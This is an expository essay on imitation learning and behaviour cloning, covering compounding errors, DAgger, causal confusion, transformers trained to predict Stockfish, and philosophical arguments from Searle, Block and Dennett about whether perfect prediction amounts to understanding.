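Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars by *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to output the action an expert took in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the standard machine learning assumption that a model will face the same kinds of cases in use as in training. When a model steers a car, its actions affect its later inputs. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the model receives views that are *out of distribution*, meaning that they are of a kind not found in its training data, which was recorded from a good driver.

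Ross and Bagnell showed that the cost of the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let e be the model's average error rate per step in the expert's own situations, let T be the number of steps, and suppose that each step can cost at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is

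e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹.

If the model makes its first mistake at step t and gets every later step wrong too, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying this by the probability that the first mistake comes at step t, then adding up over all values of t, gives an expected total of at most eT² mistakes. The total also can't exceed T, since there are only T steps.

The loss can be much smaller if the model has learned what to do after its own mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a model with error rate e in the situations it reaches itself has an extra loss of at most uTe over T steps. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is no more than 1, the extra loss is at most Te.

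For a task of 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the two limits are:

- trained only on the expert's situations: 0.01 × 40² = 16
- equally accurate in its own situations: 0.01 × 40 = 0.4

The first figure is a worst case. If errors are equally likely at every step and the model never recovers from its first one, the expected cost is only about 7. But an average error rate doesn't show when the errors happen. A model that goes wrong on the first step 40% of the time, and never goes wrong later if it got the first step right, also averages 1% over 40 steps. It has a 40% chance of incurring the cost of all 40 steps, so its expected cost is 16.

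To make a model accurate in its own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger. The model acts for a while, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the model then trains on those answers along with the original recordings. This repeats several times. A model learning to drive this way sees plenty of examples of a car near the edge of the road, each with the expert's correction. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

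Corrections help a lot when mistakes are recoverable, such as a small drift across a lane. They help less in chess. If you lose your queen for nothing, knowing exactly what a grandmaster would do next probably won't save the game, because the grandmaster would probably lose from there too. In Ross and colleagues' formula, u can then be as large as T, so the bound again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise concludes that being able to consult the expert is no better than behaviour cloning in the worst case.

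Chess also has only one result per game, rather than a penalty at every step. If a copier errs on 1% of moves, the chance of at least one error in 40 moves is at most 40 × 0.01, or 40%. A copier who makes no errors gets the expert's result, so this copier can do at most 40 percentage points worse than the expert. That is no better than the earlier worst case of 16 out of a possible 40, which is also 40%.

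Real chess predictors have much higher error rates. The best model of human players in the previous section matched 57% of moves, so its error rate was 43%. That makes the limit 40 × 0.43, or about 17, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. If a predictor like that plays well, most of its departures from the expert's moves must do little harm.

### Whether long sequences are hopeless

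A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text, so it has to continue from its own mistakes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that this dooms the method. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts.

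LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate stays the same as the answer gets longer, and that errors are never corrected. The second assumption is doubtful for text, because a writer can notice a mistake in a proof and go back to fix it, and language models do this too. If a model's 2,000-token programs work half the time, then either its error rate is about 0.03% per token or it recovers from some of its errors. The formula is correct for unrecoverable errors, but it doesn't show how common they are.

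Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave a more general reply. They showed that the dependence on T can disappear altogether under certain conditions:

- The total payoff has a fixed limit, as it does when only the result of a game counts.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns from one step carries over to others.
- The policies the model could learn include the expert's policy.
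- Training uses the *log loss*, which penalizes the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's actual action.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues restate the result in a later paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), which treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. Suppose there are N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and n recorded games. Let D be the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the complete games the trained model would produce and those the expert would produce. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

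D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the model's average payoff falls short of the expert's by at most D. For example, with a million candidates, 10,000 recorded games and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. This limit doesn't depend on the game's length, T, so it is the same for games of 40 moves and games of 4,000.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's because the two hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given and ask how much damage it can do. Foster and colleagues take the number of recorded games as given, so longer games provide more of the expert's decisions. A candidate policy that is slightly wrong at every step does more damage in a long game, but it is also easier to rule out from recordings of long games. The error rate therefore falls as T rises, which cancels the extra damage from longer games.

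The condition that the candidates include the expert's policy is the important one. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens without it and found cases in which the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is at most ε², but training with the log loss picks one whose squared distance is at least proportional to ε²T, up to a fixed ceiling. A different method avoids this in principle but is computationally impractical. They also proved that any method that adds up a loss for each step must, in the worst case, get worse at least in proportion to T.

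Vinge's Principle is about a predictor that is less capable than its target. A network too small to do anything equivalent to Deep Blue's search cannot learn Deep Blue's policy. Foster and colleagues' theorem covers learners that could become as good as the expert given enough examples, so it gives much less reassurance about a learner that could never match the expert, like the one in the chess argument.

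### A driver that watches the brake light

A model can also predict an expert very accurately from information that will be useless when the model has to act. The standard example, from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), is a model trained to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so if the light is on, the driver is very likely to be braking a moment later. The model can therefore get a low error rate by learning to brake whenever the light is on.

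This rule will also pass a test on new recordings, because the light works the same way in them. But once the model is driving, the light comes on only if the model brakes, and the model won't brake until the light is on. A second model with no view of the dashboard would have to rely on whatever made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian. It might predict the recordings less accurately but drive more safely.

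De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated control tasks and in Atari games, where they gave the model the expert's previous action along with the usual image. Models with this extra information played worse. To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then found which subset to use by letting the policy act or by asking the expert.

Real driving models have had similar trouble. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes models trained to copy recorded driving whose cars stopped and then failed to start again. In the recordings, a car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always still at the next, so low speed strongly predicts not accelerating.

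Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, later disputed this diagnosis. They argued that the problem is another case of a model's own actions changing what it sees, made worse by the model's reliance on the inputs that change most, rather than a special failure to identify causes. On their account, using a simulator can often reduce the problem without further questions to the expert. They also argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show how badly errors compound in practice.

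Either way, the example is a clear problem for premise 1. The model reliably predicts the driver's braking in any test on recorded drives, but it can't brake at the right moments itself. A defender of the premise could reply that a predictor counts as reliable only if it is also right in the situations it would get into by acting on its predictions. That rescues the premise, but then accuracy on an expert's recorded behaviour, which is what people usually measure, is not enough to satisfy it.

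The Go networks that took the age of each stone as input may have had a milder form of this problem. Unlike the brake light, a recently played stone is still a usable cue when the network plays its own games.

### Transformers trained to predict Stockfish

The most direct large test of the copying strategy in chess comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They wanted to know whether a neural network could learn to choose Stockfish's moves without searching through future positions as Stockfish does. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate the positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This gave them about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion evaluated moves. They then trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict one of three things:

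- the value of a given move, as Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after it
- the value of a given position
- Stockfish's best move, which is behaviour cloning

The move-value model rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. The position-value model rates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The cloned model plays the move it predicts Stockfish is most likely to choose.

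Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using small models with 9 million parameters. They also had models of this size play each other and rated them on the *Elo* scale, the usual one for chess, with the cloned model's rating set to zero.

| What the model predicts | Best moves matched | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
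| Value of a position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A small difference in the match rate again accompanied a large difference in strength. The cloned model matched Stockfish's move nearly as often as the position-value model did, within two percentage points. But it solved far fewer puzzles, which require a whole sequence of correct moves, and its rating was 257 Elo points lower, which means it would score only about 19% against the position-value model.

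Part of the move-value model's advantage came from having about 30 times as many training examples, since each position has many legal moves. With equal numbers of examples, it was no stronger than the position-value model, but both still beat the cloned model easily. Ruoss and colleagues' main explanation is that behaviour cloning discards information. The cloned model learns only which move Stockfish ranked first, whether the second choice was almost as good or would have lost a won game. They suspect that training on Stockfish's whole distribution over moves would largely close the gap. The value models also benefit from scoring every legal move before one is chosen, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

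The largest model, with 270 million parameters, predicted move values and solved 95.4% of a larger set of puzzles. Very few of the puzzle positions were in its training data. In a tournament against other programs it reached 2299 Elo, while Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the training data, reached 2711. By the standard Elo formula, the model would score less than 10% against the program it had learned to imitate. Against people playing *blitz* (fast chess) on Lichess, it reached 2895, which is grandmaster level.

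The model's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign when losing badly while programs don't, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs are better at punishing the model's occasional tactical mistakes.

The model also had some help from Stockfish in reaching its rating of 2895. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it rated several moves as almost certain to win and couldn't choose consistently between them. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. That would still have won if the model had followed through, but it evaluates each position with no memory of its earlier plan, so it could keep switching plans and sometimes draw or even lose. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the model play Stockfish's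 top choice among its five best moves whenever it gave all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

This shows how copying one position at a time can fail, since each of the model's choices could be defensible by itself without the series leading to a win. Stockfish can find a forced checkmate and count the moves to it, but the training data recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. The model could therefore predict these values perfectly and still be unable to finish the game.

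Taking the positions from ordinary people's games probably helped the model a great deal. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions full of amateur mistakes, including many positions that Stockfish would never have reached in its own play. DAgger achieves something similar by querying the expert about the learner's mistakes, but here millions of amateurs had already made them.

Even this broad coverage didn't prepare the 9-million-parameter model well for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. It was rated 2054 in normal chess, mostly against programs, but only 1539 in this variant. The pieces move the same way in both, and Stockfish's evaluations would have been just as good a guide to the shuffled positions, but the model couldn't predict them well enough there.

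Later work found a better way to copy Stockfish's moves when there is less training data. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DiffuSearch to predict the best move together with the positions and moves likely to follow it. DiffuSearch starts with a rough guess at the whole sequence and revises it over several passes, so the future it predicts can change its choice of the next move. With 100,000 training games, a model trained to copy only the next move matched 36.6% of Stockfish's moves and had a tournament rating of 1467. DiffuSearch matched 48.7% and reached 1995, still almost 700 points below Stockfish.

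Predicting the positions was essential. In experiments with 10,000 games, the cloned model matched 22.1% of moves. DiffuSearch matched only 15.1% when Ye and colleagues had it predict the later moves without the positions between them, but 41.3% when it predicted the positions too. A move is good because of where it leads, so it makes sense that a model predicts the move better when it also has to predict the positions that follow.

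With 100,000 games, Ye and colleagues' position-value model was nearly 400 points weaker than their cloned model. Ruoss and colleagues found the reverse with at least ten times as many games. Values contain more information than moves, but a model may need a lot of data to predict values well enough to choose between moves.

Predicting values well overall isn't enough either. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write short programs that measure features of a chess position, such as how close each pawn is to promotion, then combined the features to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Predictions from one set of features had a correlation of 0.806 with the evaluations but led to Stockfish's top move only 17.2% of the time. Predictions from another set had a correlation of 0.789 but led to it 33.5% of the time. Random choice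 would pick the top move 11.4% of the time.

This is probably because positions from different games differ a lot, and counting the pieces is often enough to tell who is winning. The positions a player can reach in one move are much more alike. A predictor can be good at comparing positions from different games but still be poor at comparing the available moves, which a player has to do on every turn.

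### Models that outplay the players they predict

The copiers discussed so far were weaker than their targets, but a copier can also be stronger. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict moves in Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models with the 1000 and 1300 caps reached ratings well above the best players in their training data when they nearly always played the move to which they gave the highest probability.

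A model that predicts players' moves can play better than those players because different players make different mistakes. In a position with one good move and six bad ones, each player might have a 40% chance of playing the good move and a 10% chance of playing each bad one. A well-calibrated model gives the good move a probability of 40%, higher than any other move, so it always finds the good move if it plays its top prediction. In a game with five such positions, a player has about a 1% chance of finding all five good moves, while the model is certain to find them.

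A model that draws its moves at random from the same probabilities gains nothing from this. Like RandomBlue, it would find the good move only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues controlled the randomness with a setting called *temperature*. The lower the temperature, the more strongly a model favours its most likely moves, and their models outplayed their training data only at low temperatures. The effect resembles a majority vote among the players, but it doesn't require many of them. Even a single player whose mistakes vary from day to day could lose to a model that always plays that player's most common move.

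The vote picks the wrong move when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them fall for a trap and 40% avoid it, the model will make the mistake every time, and do worse in that position than the average player. Voting also can't produce a move that hardly anyone considers. Zhang and colleagues' third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay the best of those players, and they attributed this to a lack of diversity in its training data.

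This doesn't contradict premise 2, because the model always makes the good move and no player in the example does, so the model isn't following any player's policy. But it does show that a low match rate need not mean weak play. The model's prediction is wrong 60% of the time in the example, always because the player blundered where the model chose the good move.

The same method is much less useful for copying a champion. Stockfish's choices in a given position vary little, so they contain few random mistakes to average away. Ruoss and colleagues thought a model trained on Stockfish's evaluations was unlikely to do significantly better than Stockfish.

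Averaging is only one way a model can do better than the people it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it skill denoising and describe two others. In skill selection, the sources are good at different things, and the model follows whichever source is good at the current task. A model trained on one player who excels at openings and another who excels at endgames might play both phases well. In skill generalization, the model combines what it learned from several sources to do something none of them could do. Abreu and colleagues studied these with simulated experts, each of whom knew part of a network of facts, and found that the diversity of the experts' data helped the model surpass them.

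## Whether correct prediction amounts to understanding

Suppose a predictor is so accurate that it can match a champion's results by playing the moves it predicts the champion would make. It is then competent at chess, and only premise 3, that nothing can be so competent without understanding, is left to test. Match rates and ratings can't show whether that premise is true. Philosophers have instead imagined predictors that are never wrong and asked what, if anything, they understand.

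### How understanding differs from prediction and competence

The working definition of understanding, a grasp of what depends on what, is close to the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. He argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to let you answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who knows only that storms tend to follow a falling barometer can forecast storms fairly well, but can't tell you whether pushing the needle back up would keep the storm away. To answer that, they would have to know that low air pressure causes both the storm and the falling needle. The model that learned to brake whenever the brake light was on lacked a similar kind of causal knowledge.

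Alison Hills set a more demanding standard in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, understanding why something is so consists of several abilities. A person who understands why a queen sacrifice works can:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- look at the features that make it work, such as a trapped king, and conclude that it will work
- start from the fact that it works and find the features responsible
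- draw conclusions and give explanations in the same way for similar positions

Hills distinguishes understanding why something is true from merely knowing why. If a grandmaster tells you that a sacrifice works because the black king has no escape, you can know why it works by taking her word for it. But if you couldn't tell whether the same idea would work with the king one square further along, you don't yet understand why it works.

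The two accounts differ on players who can't explain their moves. A fast-chess player who always senses whether a sacrifice works, and responds correctly when the position changes, does well by Woodward's standard but lacks some of Hills's abilities. The working definition follows Woodward and doesn't require explanations in words, so it is easier for a machine to meet than Hills's standard. If competence doesn't require even this much understanding, it doesn't require the kind that Hills describes.

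In simple cases, competence can clearly exist without understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and discussed it at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This is a good way to get all the food, but the chick has no idea that this is why it does it. A pocket calculator multiplies faultlessly without understanding what numbers are.

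Dennett thought that comprehension was built up out of competences and came in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that the chick and the calculator lack. He would therefore not expect a chess program to start understanding chess at some particular level of skill. A defender of premise 3 can accept the cuckoo example and say that the premise applies only to domains as varied as chess, where a few fixed responses aren't enough to do well.

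### Forecasting eclipses without explaining them

People could predict events with little understanding of them long before there were computers. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin contrasted Babylonian astronomers, who forecast events in the sky without explaining them, with the Greek thinkers of Ionia, who offered explanations but couldn't forecast.

The Babylonian methods were arithmetical. Similar eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, so an astronomer with good records could say when to watch for one. For more precise predictions, the astronomers used tables in which a quantity rose by a fixed amount each month to a maximum, then fell by the same amount each month to a minimum. In one of these tables, the distance the sun moves against the stars in a month rises and falls in steps of 0.3 degrees, between just over 28 degrees and just over 30.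 An astronomer could use the table without any opinion about what the sun is or why its speed changes.

Anaximander, an Ionian of the sixth century BC, thought that the sun and moon were openings in great rings of fire enclosed in mist, and that an eclipse happened when an opening became blocked. His theory offers an explanation of why the light goes out during an eclipse, but it doesn't help predict when the next one will happen.

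Toulmin and June Goodfield drew the same contrast in *The Fabric of the Heavens*. In a passage reproduced by Science 2.0, they wrote that the Babylonians' work made eclipses predictable but no more intelligible than before, and left people free to think of the planets however they pleased. They traced the demand for explanations mainly to Greece. According to Science 2.0, they also held that the Greeks were relatively bad at predicting astronomical events for a long time.

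The historian Francesca Rochberg (2018) gives the Babylonians more credit. She argues that they used models to find out how things in the sky behave, although their schemes don't clearly refer to anything that exists there. They evidently had more than a list of dates, since a rule of a few lines that works for centuries captures something about how the sun and moon move.

By the working definition, neither group understood eclipses. Babylonian astronomers could not have used their arithmetic to work out what would happen to eclipses if the moon were twice as far away, because the arithmetic contained no distances. Anaximander could have given an answer, but it would have been wrong.

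The Babylonians show that a person can predict new events accurately without understanding them. But their example doesn't refute premise 3, because their forecasts didn't make them competent at anything the planets do. Planetary motions also repeat, which makes them much easier to predict by rule than a chess champion's moves. To test the premise, we need a predictor that forecasts those moves just as accurately, with just as little understanding of why they are good.

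### Carrying out Deep Blue's program by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's statement of Vinge's Principle pointed out that a person could carry out Deep Blue's program on paper. The reader wrote that if people can do whatever the program does, only more slowly, it feels wrong to say that Deep Blue is better at chess than we are.

Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a fairly normal time for a tournament move. Someone who worked through those positions at one a minute, without sleeping, would need about 68,000 years to predict a single move.

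Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a reason to think that the time a calculation takes matters for knowledge as well as for convenience. In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and we could write a program guaranteed to find it eventually, but nobody would say that we know what it is. Aaronson suggests this is because we have no fast way to work it out. He similarly suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method that answers a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. On this view, the person with the paper doesn't know Deep Blue's next move until they finish the 68,000 years of calculation.

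Suppose, however, that the person is an extremely fast clerk who has never heard of chess. Given a position written as a string of numbers, the clerk follows the program's instructions and always produces the string of numbers that stands for Deep Blue's move.

John Searle used an example with the same structure in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce sensible answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs the program but doesn't understand Chinese.

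A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this only puts the system inside the man, and that he may be as unaware of what it understands as he is of what his brain cells are doing.

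The reply has some force for the chess clerk. The clerk alone can't tell you whether a sacrifice would still work with the enemy rook one square to the left. But if you write out the altered position as numbers, the clerk can use the program to give you the move Deep Blue would make and Deep Blue's estimate of who is winning. Together, the clerk and the program can answer questions about how things would go if the position were different.

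Removing one part of a system and testing the rest can help show where its chess knowledge is. Aaronson uses a similar test against the argument, made by Searle among others, that anything complicated enough can count as running any program. According to that argument, you could interpret a waterfall as choosing chess moves if you labeled its states in the right way. Aaronson replies that to actually choose a move this way, you would have to translate a position into a state of the water, then translate a later state back into a good move, and the translation would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could be replaced with an equally good one that doesn't, using about the same time and memory.

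The clerk is as replaceable as the waterfall, since anyone else who can follow instructions would produce the same moves. The program isn't replaceable, because it contains the rules for judging positions that Deep Blue's builders wrote with the help of strong players, and its search computes what each move leads to. So if anything here understands chess, it is the running program, and the clerk's ignorance is irrelevant. There is little reason to think that the program understands chess on a computer but not on paper, so the clerk adds nothing to the objection that Deep Blue itself poses to premise 3.

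The reply is less convincing when the instructions describe the agent instead of being its program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a robot that looks like you and has a tiny person inside. This person reads only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person deduces from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. The robot predicts your answers perfectly, but Block thinks it simulates your thoughts without having them.

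Block admits that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing around and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block's considered view is that some systems run by a person following rules would be intelligent, but that this robot would not be, because its inner states don't cause one another the way ours do.

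### Looking up every answer in a table

Block's best-known example is a machine that does even less internal processing. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is huge but finite, because a person can type only so much in that time. Block imagines a large team of programmers who pick out every conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types the next sentence from it. After your reply, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

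This machine would always have a sensible answer, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the tape.

A lookup table for chess would list every legal position and the move Deep Blue would make in it. Anyone who could find the right row could predict Deep Blue perfectly. They could also say what it would do if the rook were one square to the left, since that position has its own row. This is a problem for the working definition, which takes correct answers to such questions to show a grasp of what depends on what, because finding a row requires no such grasp. Correct answers are only evidence of understanding, and they are not good evidence if they could all have come from a table.

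A table can give correct answers even if its makers didn't understand why they are correct. The makers of the table of Aunt Bertha's sentences did understand them, as would grandmasters who filled in a chess table by hand. But chess players actually use *endgame tablebases*, which computers generated by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards. These tables record the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces on the board, including the kings. They cover about 420 trillion positions in less than 20 terabytes. In the longest win found this way, one side forces checkmate in 549 moves, and grandmasters can't make sense of most of them. The programmers understood the rules of chess and their own method, but nobody had to understand why those moves win.

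Block thinks the conversation machine is unintelligent because it processes information in such an elementary way. In a footnote, he writes that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so his argument doesn't rely on its makers.

A more damaging reply is that nobody could build the complete table. Block considers this objection to his own machine, using an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Aaronson lets the conversation run to 10²⁰ bits, so the number of digits in the table's size would itself be about 20 digits long. He cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10¹²² bits.

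Chess is small enough that a table listing a move for every legal position would easily fit in the universe. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. With eight bits for each move and one atom for each bit, the table would weigh around 10²⁰ kilograms, about as much as a large asteroid. But filling it in at a billion rows per second would take about a billion billion times the present age of the universe.

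If tables of this size are impossible, a real predictor must work some other way. Aaronson describes how critics of Searle used this point to argue that a program that could hold a conversation and fit inside an ordinary computer would have to be compact and efficient, and that we could explain this only by supposing it had representations of abstract concepts and some ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but doesn't commit himself to it. If it is right, a compact program would have a mind, while an enormous table that gave exactly the same answers would lack one because of its size.

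Someone can judge a real predictor without answering that question, as long as they know it isn't using a complete table. Its correct answers in unfamiliar positions are then evidence that it does more than retrieve stored answers.

Block's main response is that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is fair, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, but it doesn't help a critic who wants to show that some actual chess model works like a table. His more practical response, which does help, is that a machine wouldn't need the whole table to perform as well as people do. It could use a vocabulary of only 850 words, store shared beginnings of conversations once, and fill the gaps with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which picked out key words and turned the user's statements into questions. These measures only postpone the point at which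 the table becomes too big, but Block thinks they might postpone it long enough.

In chess, tablebases cover positions with only a few pieces left, and many programs play their opening moves from memory, so a predictor could do very well in both phases by looking moves up. The argument that a lookup table would be too large applies only to positions that nobody could have stored in advance, so it can't rule out lookup in a predictor tested only on well-known openings and simple endgames. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the underlying trade-off, in which enough memory can reduce inference to a minimum. The less of the table a predictor has room for, the more it has to work out.

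### Relaying moves between two grandmasters

Someone can produce grandmaster moves without a program or a table by copying them from a grandmaster. Block tells the story of Jones, who plays two of the world's best grandmasters at the same time, taking black against the first and white against the second. When the first grandmaster opens, Jones makes the same move on the second board. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other and Jones only relays their moves.

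Jones is certain to score one point out of two, either from a win and a loss or from two draws. That would be a remarkable result for a club player. Block reports that the philosopher Georges Rey, who suggested examples like this to him, said the story was true. The trick also appears in the mathematician John Conway's theory of games, in which a player can avoid losing a pair of mirror-image games by copying each move from one to the other.

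Strictly speaking, Jones predicts nothing, because he learns each move only after the second grandmaster has made it. But to the first grandmaster, he seems to know exactly what a grandmaster would play in every position, and spectators who can see only one of the boards couldn't tell that he isn't predicting.

The whole system obviously understands chess in this case, because one part of it is a grandmaster, but that doesn't mean Jones does. If the second grandmaster goes home, Jones has no more moves to offer, whereas Block's conversation machine would keep working after its programmers had left. Block compares Jones's kind of performance to an echo, which is evidence of its source's intelligence but is misleading about the thing that produces it.

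The argument from size doesn't apply to Jones, because he needs only enough memory for one move. His access to an expert disqualifies him. Like the cheat with a phone, he isn't competent by himself, so he is a problem for premise 2, not premise 3.

It is easy to build a less obvious version of the same thing by accident. If some of the games used to test a model were also in its training data, its correct predictions may repeat the experts' moves from those games.

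### Predicting people from physics alone

A predictor could also know everything about the agent's body and nothing about chess. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes Martians to whom humans are as simple as a thermostat is to an engineer. They predict the stock market's closing figures days in advance by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without it ever occurring to them that anyone there wants or believes anything.

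The example came from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who meant it as an objection to Dennett. Dennett thinks we predict people mostly by treating them as rational agents, which means working out what they ought to believe and want, given their situation, and expecting them to act accordingly. He also thinks that anything we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs. Nozick's Martians don't need this method because they can use physics, so it might seem that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who aren't clever enough to do the same.

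Dennett answers that the Martians miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict how his fingers will move on the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. The market would have gone on the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if a different broker had placed it. If the Martians don't see that all of these would have been the same order, they have missed the pattern, which supports predictions of its own.

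He shows the power of such patterns with a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the phone and say that her caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian, to whom the human's success looks like magic, makes the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

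Dennett points out that his own story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the ideas of belief and desire to us, but that they must have these ideas if they predict and communicate with each other.

A Martian could predict a chess champion's move by calculating that the champion's arm will move in a certain way and that a piece of wood will end up 20 centimetres from where it started. It may not recognize this as the same move that another player makes by clicking on a screen. It also couldn't say whether any other move would have won, because it doesn't know what winning is.

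Dennett's answer therefore supports the view that perfect prediction isn't understanding. It doesn't defend premise 3. The Martian can answer some questions about how things could have been different, since it can move the rook's particles one square to the left and run the calculation again. If it did this for enough positions, it might notice that the champion's choice depends on where the pieces stand and not on what they are made of, and it might eventually discover chess. But it could have gone on predicting perfectly without that discovery.

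A defender of the premise has to look for the chess knowledge elsewhere, and the obvious place is the Martian's calculation. To predict the champion particle by particle, the Martian has to calculate everything that happens in the champion's brain, so the calculation is in effect a copy of the champion. The Martian is then in much the same position as the clerk with Deep Blue's program. Someone who thinks that a system can understand chess when its human part doesn't could say the same of the Martian and its calculation.

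Block disagrees. He describes a computer that reproduces your behaviour by calculating the paths of all your particles. He says that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating those paths to mimic you. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully argued for this.

Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method whose resource needs don't grow exponentially, which would exclude the conversation table. Block replied that the computer's particle calculation may not need exponentially growing resources. The same equations apply at every moment, so a machine that could simulate you for an hour might simulate you for a decade with the same equipment. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it may be physically impossible, but exponential growth isn't the reason. It is safer to exclude the Martian on the ground that it needs a complete description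 of the champion's brain, which no ordinary predictor has.

### What a real predictor needs

These examples refute the simple claim that a perfect predictor must understand the domain, at least if you count the person or thing that announces the predictions as the predictor. They leave a more modest version of premise 3:

*A predictor that works with limited memory and time, without access to the agent or a copy of it, and on new positions, needs something that does the work of domain knowledge.*

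| Predictor | Where the chess knowledge is | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk with Deep Blue's program | The program | It has a copy of the agent, and takes too long |
| Complete table of moves | The table's entries | It needs too much memory |
| Jones | The other grandmaster | He has access to an expert who supplies the moves |
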